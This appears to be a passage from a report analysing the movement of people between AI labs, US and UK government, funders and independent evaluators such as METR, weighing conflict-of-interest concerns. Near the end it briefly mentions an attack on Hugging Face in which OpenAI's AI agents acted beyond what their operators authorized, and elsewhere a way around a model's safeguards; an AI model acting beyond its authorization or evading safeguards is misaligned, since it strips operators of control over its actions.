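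Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the Politico story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" seems too strong, because Open Philanthropy published its grants. But someone who met a senator's aide to discuss an AI bill could not easily have known who paid the aide.

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz took the criticism further in letters to federal agencies about their use of the IPA. He wrote that AI fellows might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders" and that large AI companies were using them to advance an anti-competitive agenda.

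The most detailed evidence concerns Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, a senior researcher at CSET, through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to help write AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House.

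Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had scrupulously followed the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Congress had passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had used it to hire AI experts too. Horizon says that it is nonpartisan and that its funders don't choose fellows or direct their work. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

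### Who pays, who gives orders and who gains

The critics tend to treat funding as proof that the funder has control, and control as proof that it profits, but both control and profit need their own evidence.

Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll, and the government reimbursed his salary and benefits every month. Open Philanthropy had funded the center he came from, which is a real tie, but it didn't pay for his work in the White House. By contrast, a fellow in a Senate office who lives on a philanthropic stipend might not be there without the donor.

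The donor doesn't give the fellow orders, and a senator can ignore her advice or send her home. A weaker but more plausible worry is that she has a reason not to annoy a single philanthropy if it funds many of the think tanks and research centers that might hire her next. An official who wants to work in industry similarly has a reason to seem reasonable to every company. Buchanan had a professorship to go back to, which probably made him less dependent than most fellows.

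Moskovitz could have gained financially if chip controls held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A 1 percent increase on a $500 million stake would have been worth $5 million. But when Matheny brought Buchanan in, Anthropic was a new company with no product, and Buchanan had written about computing power as a national security issue in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Many people in both parties wanted to limit China's access to chips for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

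A funder can also advance its goals without making money. Open Philanthropy cared about catastrophic risks from AI, and it could increase the attention they received in Washington by supporting people who already worried about them, without giving those people instructions. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and noted the objection that this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight. Moving the Anthropic shares to a charity does not address that kind of influence.

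Politico's warning that the network might benefit the leading labs is easier to test when the labs themselves fund the fellows. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to fund AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices. AAAS was an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, as Horizon is between Coefficient Giving and its fellows, but the companies had a direct commercial interest in AI legislation. A lab that can't lend a researcher to an agency under the IPA can still help fund a fellow in the office of a senator who is drafting AI legislation.

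## Former military and intelligence officials at AI companies

AI labs usually can't lend staff to US agencies, but they can hire people who used to work there. Some former soldiers and intelligence officers protect AI companies from spies, others sell to defense agencies or try to shape national security policy, and a few sit on boards and advisory councils. The risks depend on the job. A salesperson's old contacts could unfairly influence a contract, while a security chief is more likely to cause problems for the lab's own staff.

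### Protecting the labs from spies

In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said that AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees could see.

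OpenAI began recruiting for this work well before the arrest. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Constantin, who summarized that report, also found a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities.

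Anthropic made 33 counterintelligence hires in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI made 22, up from nine in 2025. These figures, which Ma took from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, count people by their current job, so they don't show how many used to work for the government. But the labs clearly want such people. OpenAI asked for a US security clearance and eight years' experience in an advertisement for a senior investigator, and offered a base salary of up to $500,000, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). In early 2024, OpenAI asked for three years' experience for a more junior version of the job and offered up to $275,000.

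The public benefits when these hires help prevent the theft of model weights, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards and no testing agency could do much about it afterwards. Counterintelligence specialists also have little to do with government contracts or regulation, so their old contacts are less likely to distort either.

The main danger is to whistleblowers. If an engineer sent CAISI internal test results because she believed her lab had misled it, the access logs that would expose a leak to a foreign government would expose hers too, and an experienced investigator would know where to look. To avoid frightening whistleblowers, a lab could bar its security team from investigating reports to regulators. The government may also lose some of its own counterintelligence staff, since $500,000 is about two and a half times the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Christopher Falkenberg,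 a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that there weren't enough experienced people to meet the demand.

### Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's board

Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, ran the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command until February 2024. He joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI (2024) said his experience would help it protect its supercomputers, model weights and customer data, and learn how AI could detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and similar institutions. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical decisions across the company.

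Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called OpenAI's appointment of a former NSA director to its board "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He said there was only one reason to make such an appointment (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*).

Snowden didn't give his reason, but presumably he meant surveillance. US law already lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, so the NSA doesn't need an ally on the board for that. A board with a former NSA director might resist such demands less, and outsiders would have trouble finding out because the orders are secret. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't come close to showing a betrayal. OpenAI's stated reasons are also plausible, because few people know more than Nakasone about how foreign governments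 break into computer networks. It is less obvious that this experience would help him judge whether a model is safe to release.

His position became more sensitive in June 2026, when President Trump's executive order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Nakasone was still on OpenAI's board in November. By the time of the order he had been out of government for more than two years, so the temporary limits on lobbying his old colleagues had run out. There is no sign that he has talked to them about OpenAI's models, but a competitor might reasonably wonder. (Anthropic isn't in a great position to complain, since the NSA's former cybersecurity director advises it.)

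### Anthropic's national security council

That adviser, Dave Luber, belongs to an 11-member council that Anthropic announced in August 2025. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists the members, who come from both parties. They include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Patrick Shanahan, who was acting defense secretary in Trump's first term; and Jon Tester, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on defense spending. Two others, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, ran the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons.

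Anthropic said that the council would help it find uses for AI in areas such as intelligence analysis, build partnerships with government and develop industry standards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for the company to secure its place in a lucrative market. The council could easily serve both purposes. A former head of a nuclear weapons agency would be useful to a company trying to stop its model from helping people build bombs, and would also have contacts at the Energy Department.

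The council only advises, but one of its members, Richard Fontaine, is also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to Anthropic, selects members of the company's board of directors. Fontaine spent four years on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board.

Some members also had other jobs that could conflict with their role on the council. When Anthropic announced the council, Mike Kuiken and Josh Hodges were serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Anthropic supports tighter limits on selling chips to China, so if the commission recommended them, it would be helping a company that two of its members advised, though they might well have favored such limits anyway. Shanahan was on the board of Leidos, a large defense contractor that might one day have to choose between Anthropic's models and a competitor's.

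### Selling to agencies and shaping policy

Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official who worked on special operations, now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, Anthropic's head of sales to civilian agencies, held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, where he implemented its first AI task force, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*. He also advises CSET, the Georgetown center that lent Ben Buchanan to the White House.

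Former officials know how an agency decides what to buy, who has to approve it and which security requirements usually keep new suppliers out. This knowledge can help both the agency and the lab, because a supplier that understands what soldiers need is less likely to sell them something useless. The risk is that the agency listens more readily to a former colleague than to a stranger with a better product.

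Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, works on national security policy at OpenAI. Tarun Chhabra, another former National Security Council official, does the same at Anthropic. Policy advisers might help their company decide which military uses to allow, or argue for chip export controls that would affect every lab, and neither task requires them to win a particular contract.

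In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), the advocacy group Revolving Door Project argued that hiring Mulligan and Baker could give OpenAI an advantage in defense contracting, but it didn't identify a contract that either had helped win. The group also wants the next Democratic administration to keep people who went to AI companies out of top jobs, especially those in AI policy or purchasing.

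All four served under President Biden. Most of his appointees left government in January 2025, so the labs probably didn't hire these four mainly for their current contacts. The labs may be paying for knowledge of how the departments work, or betting that these people's friends will be back in power in a few years. If they are making that bet, nobody could measure the benefit yet.

### Dan Driscoll

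In November 2026, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had left his job as Army secretary two months earlier after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Driscoll went to law school with Vice President JD Vance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*), so he may have better access to the White House than to Hegseth's office.

He is senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said he would work particularly with US allies and help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that the company was hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies.

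The focus on allies matters because the limits on former US officials mostly concern contact with US agencies, so Driscoll can approach a foreign defense ministry much more freely than he can approach the Pentagon. He also has recent contacts abroad, having negotiated with Ukrainian and European officials over the war with Russia while he was Army secretary. OpenAI's decision to open Daybreak, its cyber-defense program, to Ukraine can't be credited to him, because it came before the company announced his appointment.

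Showing that the prospect of a job at OpenAI influenced him in office would require evidence that he treated OpenAI better than its competitors, or that he was already discussing a job. He pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of having its own custom-built, which would help OpenAI but also hundreds of other companies. He was also in charge when the Army commissioned OpenAI's Kevin Weil into Detachment 201, but that unit took executives from other companies too.

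### Influence over buying and over rules

An agency that favors a lab when buying AI tools may waste public money or give its staff a worse tool, while favoritism by a regulator may harm people who have never used the lab's product.

Favoritism in government purchasing is also easier to catch, because a losing bidder has a reason to complain, as Oracle did over the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. But a weak safety rule could benefit every lab, leaving only outsiders to object.

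The government's roles as buyer and regulator can still overlap. An agency that relies on one lab's models for its daily work has a reason to oppose any rule that would delay the next model, even if nobody from the lab lobbies it. A buyer can also act much like a regulator by demanding changes to a product and punishing a company that refuses, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Months of talks failed, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. It more typically gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation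 for Anthropic's views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that restricted models might shut down in the middle of a military operation.

The technology trade group CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what could count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain about their position.

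### Did the hires change any outcomes?

The order of events rules out some explanations:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Nakasone joins the board | |
| Late 2024 | Forms a partnership with Anduril, a defense company | |
| June 2025 | Wins a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million | |
| July 2025 | | Signs a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| August 2025 | Hires Mahairas | Announces its council |
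| February 2026 | Agrees to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network | |
| March 2026 | | Pentagon labels it a supply-chain risk |
| November 2026 | Hires Driscoll | |

New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* noted that Anthropic's agreement came a month before the council was formed. The council therefore didn't win the agreement, unless some members were already helping privately. Driscoll joined OpenAI too late to have won either of its Pentagon deals.

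Nakasone joined OpenAI's board a year before the company won its Pentagon contract, and that timing is the only evidence that he may have helped win it. The Decoder's *OpenAI appoints former NSA director to board of directors as cybersecurity expert* reported that the company was already working with the US military on cybersecurity when he joined. The Pentagon also gave Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling in July 2025, which suggests that it was seeking several suppliers rather than favoring one.

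OpenAI's classified-network deal followed the breakdown between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Mulligan probably worked on the deal, since such deals are her job, but the Pentagon had an obvious reason to look for another supplier regardless of who was selling.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that former officials can't always get a company what it wants. Anthropic had a former acting defense secretary and a former chair of the defense spending subcommittee on its council, and the Pentagon blacklisted it anyway. The council may have kept the talks going longer. It may also be that nobody's contacts could have helped, because the two sides understood each other well and disagreed about autonomous weapons.

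The same episode counts against the opposite fear, that people from the military and intelligence agencies will bring their old employers' outlook into the labs. Anthropic did not accept Hegseth's terms, even if its advisers pressed it to.

Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) described defense and intelligence contracts as a lifeline for AI companies whose valuations might fall, and said the companies were hiring former agency chiefs both to secure contracts and to reassure the administration. Reassuring the administration may be worth more than the contracts. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It had a reason to choose a high figure because it was suing, but even $2 billion would be ten times the most its Pentagon agreement could have brought in. A former official who prevented such a dispute would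 have saved the company many times her salary, even if she won no contracts.

To establish more than timing, an investigator would need records like those the Pentagon's inspector general had for JEDI, such as emails, meeting attendance lists, and successive drafts of the requirements. These will be harder to get for work on classified networks, where even a losing competitor may not be allowed to see why it lost.

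## Former policy officials and legislative staff at AI companies

AI companies also hire people who used to write policy in the White House, a government department or a legislator's office. Their main job is to help the company deal with rules and laws. OpenAI's Global Affairs team "builds authentic, collaborative relationships with policymakers", according to the company's job advertisement for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*.

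### What the company is paying for

A former official can bring a policy team an understanding of how government makes decisions, knowledge of unannounced decisions, contacts, and credibility with a political party. Some of these lose value much faster than others.

Former officials' knowledge of process stays useful longest. Someone who has steered an executive order through the White House knows which agencies will comment on a draft, whose objection can stop it and when it's too late to change the wording. A new president changes some of this, but bills still go through committees and agencies still have to seek public comment on most new rules.

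Knowledge of unannounced decisions loses its value fastest, because it is useless once the government announces or drops the decision. It is more useful when officials never publish their rules. Someone who had worked on the administration's unpublished framework for testing models could save a lab a lot of guessing about which models the framework covers, even without passing on anything classified.

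Some of the most useful knowledge former officials bring to AI companies is about disputes within government. In June 2026, Axios reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was planning to leave. Someone in Lind's position would know which office a company should call first, though that could change within weeks.

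The number of useful contacts a former official has in government depends heavily on elections. Suppose a former White House official has 20 such contacts, of whom 15 are political appointees and five are career civil servants. When the other party takes over, only the five civil servants remain. If her own party wins four years later and a third of the appointees return, she has 10 again, some of them in more senior jobs than before.

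Credibility with one party can become a liability while the other party is in power. A company that expects power to change hands may still want that credibility for later.

### Lobbying on a policy you wrote

US ethics law restricts policy officials less than it restricts people who handled contracts. The permanent ban in section 207 covers specific cases and contracts but not national strategies, so someone who drafted a strategy can usually lobby the government about it as soon as any cooling-off period ends.

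Congressional staff have even more freedom, because the permanent ban doesn't apply to their work in Congress. An aide who drafted an AI bill can later lobby for a lab on the same bill. Aides who earned at least three-quarters of a member's salary, about $130,000, face some limits for a year after leaving. A senator's aide can't lobby anyone in the Senate, while a House member's aide is barred only from lobbying her old boss's office. Both can lobby the other chamber immediately.

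Congress has struggled to pass technology laws, so the labs also need people who know state legislatures. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reported that OpenAI had hired Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, to lead its state policy work in the Southeast. Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, got the same job for the Northeast. She is also the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, and cooling-off rules can do little about family ties.

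Harvill-Childs came from Meta and Schumer from Amazon, so neither came straight from government. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026), OpenAI had also hired lobbying and policy executives from TikTok and Google.

### Counting Biden's officials

The best-known count of these hires is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project. First published on August 3, it covers more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who have gone to the AI industry. In its August 12 newsletter, the group counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

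These three companies therefore account for less than half the list, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone for about a third. The group counts any firm that depends heavily on AI, including chip makers, defense companies, consultancies, lobbying groups and investment firms with prominent stakes in AI start-ups. Its newsletter also places RAISE US, a worker-retraining nonprofit co-led by Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, within the wider industry. This broad definition is reasonable for studying the industry's political reach, but it makes the "over 100" figure too high for frontier labs alone.

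The researchers searched for former officials working for AI companies or sitting on their boards, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. They judged seniority by people's titles and the scope of their work. Such a search will miss people who keep their careers off the internet. The total will grow as the researchers keep looking, and they plan to use Freedom of Information requests to find more names.

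A bigger problem is that the list gives no baseline for its total. A president fills about 4,000 political jobs. If everyone on the list had held one, 100 people would be 2.5 percent of those jobs, and a smaller share of everyone who held them over four years. To judge whether AI companies hired an unusual number of Biden officials, one would need to know how many went to banks, hospitals or law firms, and how many officials from earlier administrations went to technology companies.

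The list also covers only one party. That suits the group's aim of influencing whom the next Democratic administration appoints, and the group criticizes Trump's officials elsewhere. But the list isn't evidence that the labs prefer Democrats. In August 2026 Biden's appointees had been out of office for about a year and a half, while many of Trump's were still in their jobs and so unavailable to hire.

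The list is more useful for seeing what kinds of experience companies want. Two of OpenAI's hires, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, came from the Commerce Department office that subsidized American chip factories, where Dwyer directed the assembly of a $39 billion investment portfolio. All nine of Meta's hires came from the State Department or the White House. One of them, Molly Montgomery, had worked on European affairs and became a director of public policy at Meta, which has spent years arguing with European regulators. The companies seem to have hired these people for their expertise at least as much as for their connections in Washington.

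### Elizabeth Kelly and Tino Cuéllar

Elizabeth Kelly's move is the closest match to the concern that regulators may favor their future employers. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic in March as head of beneficial deployments, a job that mostly involves getting the company's models to people in areas such as education and health.

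The gap was only about a month, so her knowledge of unannounced decisions could still have had some value. But Biden's appointees were leaving anyway, so she needed a new job however strict she had been, and her new one isn't mainly about lobbying. Section 207 would also permanently bar her from contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf about the testing agreement if she had worked on it personally. There's no public sign that her institute favored Anthropic, though with two companies under agreement and only a few published tests, there is very little to compare.

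Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, also later became an adviser to Anthropic. This is relevant to the dispute over his White House work on limiting chip exports, because Anthropic supported those limits. It doesn't show that he had a role there in mind when he worked on them.

Tino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose report helped shape SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The law requires high-revenue developers to report on safety, protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it. In 2026 Cuéllar became the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide.

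His path into the company may matter more than his work for California. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January and stepped down to take the job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, the trust exists to hold the company to its public benefit mission. A trustee who might want to work for the company has the same reason to be agreeable as a regulator who might want to work for a bank, and government ethics rules don't cover trustees. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on anyone, but a waiting period before trustees can join the company would be simple to adopt and would burden Anthropic very little.

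### British politicians

Rishi Sunak, whose government founded UK AISI, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He had left office 15 months earlier, so he still had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. The committee was concerned that people might see the jobs as giving the companies unfair access to the British government. It told him not to lobby the government for them, or advise them on bids for government contracts, until two years after he left office. He said he would advise on global economic and geopolitical trends and give his pay to charity.

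The conditions covered the contacts that had already lost the most value because Sunak's party was in opposition. They did not bar him from introducing Anthropic to a foreign leader he had met as prime minister. They expired in July 2026, although the House of Commons separately forbids its members to lobby for pay.

George Osborne faced no such conditions. He had been chancellor, Britain's finance minister, until 2016, so the two-year period had long since ended when OpenAI announced in December 2025 that he would run OpenAI for Countries, its program for helping governments build data centers and adopt its products. After more than nine years, he can't have known of any pending decisions. OpenAI was presumably paying for his reputation, his experience of how finance ministries work and the foreign politicians he could still reach.

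The time between jobs gives a rough idea of what each company could have been buying:

| Person | Last relevant public job | New role | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic executive | About 1 month |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | OpenAI executive | 11 months |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | Part-time adviser to Anthropic | 15 months |
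| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff | Anthropic director | 5 years |
| George Osborne | Chancellor | OpenAI executive | Over 9 years |

### When a hire makes enemies

In early 2025, Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers, which aggravated people working on AI in the Trump administration, according to two people who spoke to The Information. That June, the company nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, but instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

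In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, publicly accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). On March 1, 2026, he wrote on X that Biden's AI staffers had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

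Sacks was using "regulatory capture" much as Stigler might have, to mean rules that protect big companies from new competitors. He later said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). A licensing system could well protect big companies in this way. SB 53 is a poor example, because its reporting duties fall on developers with high revenues. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance.

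It's hard to tell how much the hires themselves hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2026) says the company has had a "far rougher ride" in Washington than OpenAI, but traces the two worst episodes to a contract dispute and a way around a model's safeguards. OpenAI had also hired more Biden officials than Anthropic by August 2026, so the number of such hires doesn't explain why Anthropic fared worse.

The backgrounds of Anthropic's hires may have mattered more than their number. Kelly, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had been among the people most responsible for Biden's approach to AI, which Sacks was working to undo. Hiring them gave Sacks an easy way to link the company to policies he already opposed, though he would probably have attacked its support for state regulation even if it had hired nobody from the Biden administration.

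Anthropic has since tried to improve its standing with Republicans. On February 13, 2026, it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Liddell had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, so Anthropic also had business reasons to appoint him. The company hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump, and spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million. These efforts did not prevent the Pentagon's blacklisting in March or the export controls in June, though Anthropic might have fared worse without them.

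### Why Dean Ball joined OpenAI

Dean Ball, OpenAI's best-known hire from the Trump administration, worked in the White House science office from April to August 2025 and was the main drafter of the AI Action Plan. He joined OpenAI on July 6, 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, and soon got into trouble with the administration too.

He gave his reasons in *That Untravell'd World*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He had come to believe that the labs would shape, and sometimes make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. He thought his ideas about this would remain "hopelessly abstract" if he stayed outside them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he also argued that many of these decisions would concern models a lab uses internally before any release. Laws that apply only when a company releases a model would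 come too late to affect those decisions.

This is a serious argument, but it would justify almost any policy expert in joining a lab. Ball tried to address the obvious objection by negotiating his independence. He wrote that he wouldn't need OpenAI's approval before publishing his newsletter, posts on X or forthcoming book, and that he wouldn't have taken the job otherwise. There are exceptions for matters such as lawsuits and confidential plans. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told Axios that disagreement with him would be "a good thing" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

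Global Affairs handles OpenAI's lobbying, but Ball's separate team, Strategic Futures, also works on proposals for legislation. Ball remains a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. *Dean Ball*, a Revolving Door Project profile in a series about "AI villains", lists several of the think tank's former staff and fellows who are now in government, including a senior adviser at CAISI. Contacts through the think tank don't depend on how recently he left the White House.

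The profile also notes that Ball supports overriding state AI laws, one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities, and that both he and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI hired Ball two years later, so the job can't explain his opposition to the bill. The company more likely chose someone who already agreed with it on much of this. Ball more or less acknowledges as much, writing that he took the job partly because he shared many of the leadership's goals and values. A lab can influence policy by giving a sympathetic expert more information and a bigger audience, without changing the expert's views.

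Ball's critics in the administration had nearly the opposite complaint. On June 26, after announcing his move to OpenAI, he published an essay arguing that the government's voluntary testing program was really a licensing system. "Nobody I know in the Trump administration has any frontier AI experience," he added, according to SmarterX. Less than two weeks after he started work, a senior administration official publicly attacked his views on regulation. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested this could complicate OpenAI's relationship with the government.

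He has continued to say things that a lobbyist probably wouldn't. He said he would have resigned from the White House over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that in an October lecture he criticized the AI industry for its "silent consensus" that AI is bound to take more and more control of companies and governments.

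However, criticizing the industry in general is much easier than criticizing one's employer. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, his team's first blog post, Ball (2026) cited the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI agents can act in ways their operators never authorized, but he didn't mention that the agents were OpenAI's. Most people reading OpenAI's website in August would have known that already, so the omission may mean nothing. A better test will come when OpenAI opposes a bill that Ball would have supported as an outsider, though if he keeps quiet, readers may not be able to tell whether he has changed his mind or is protecting confidential information.

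## Movement between independent evaluators and the labs

US government ethics law doesn't apply to independent evaluators, because they are private organizations. A researcher can leave a lab and immediately join a nonprofit that examines the lab's models, and only the nonprofit's own policies can require her to wait or sell her shares in the lab.

Two weeks after leaving Anthropic, Joe Benton announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would soon join METR. METR was then assessing Anthropic, so Benton would have been an obvious person to ask about the company, though it would have been awkward for him to help judge it.

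### What independence consists of

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who controls its access to models and data, what ties its staff have to the lab, and whether it can publish its findings. METR's assessment of Anthropic was strong on some of these and weak on others.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

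METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are worth cash. But METR can't use them to pay expenses such as rent, so they are more like part of its access to the models than like a fee.

The access itself is a bigger weakness, because Anthropic can withdraw it. Gyges argues that METR's staff must know this, and that Anthropic couldn't throw out a real regulator. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid offending the lab, even if nobody threatens it.

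Anthropic could also redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. But METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on redacted evidence. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but can't check much of the reasoning.

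METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, a sensitive time to criticize the company. The disagreement was fairly mild, but it is some evidence that METR's ties haven't kept it from disagreeing publicly.

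In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some lab staff.

### Moves in both directions

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center (ARC) originally housed METR. Tom Cunningham later moved from OpenAI to METR. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), METR then credited him on a report that evaluated OpenAI. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, runs Guidelight, another member of the evaluators' main association. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites Hedley's career as an example of how entangled these organizations are with the industry.

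Some of the best-known people who went the other way came from a funder. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which had funded ARC. He wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he planned to explore safety standards for labs, which ARC was also working on. He helped develop standards that evaluators might apply, then left for a think tank, explaining in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. In early 2025, about two years after his leave began, he joined Anthropic, one of the companies that the evaluators assess.

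Joe Carlsmith followed him from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. Their former colleague Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report at Open Philanthropy on how AI might take over, now works at METR. Former staff of the same funder therefore work at both the evaluator and the company it evaluates, and they may find it hard to be strict with each other.

Training programs also supply staff to both the labs and the evaluators, but the available data don't show in what proportion. For example, GovAI reports how many of its research fellows stay in AI governance, but it doesn't separate jobs at Google DeepMind from jobs at UK AISI. Programs could easily publish a breakdown by type of employer.

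### Carlsmith's case for joining

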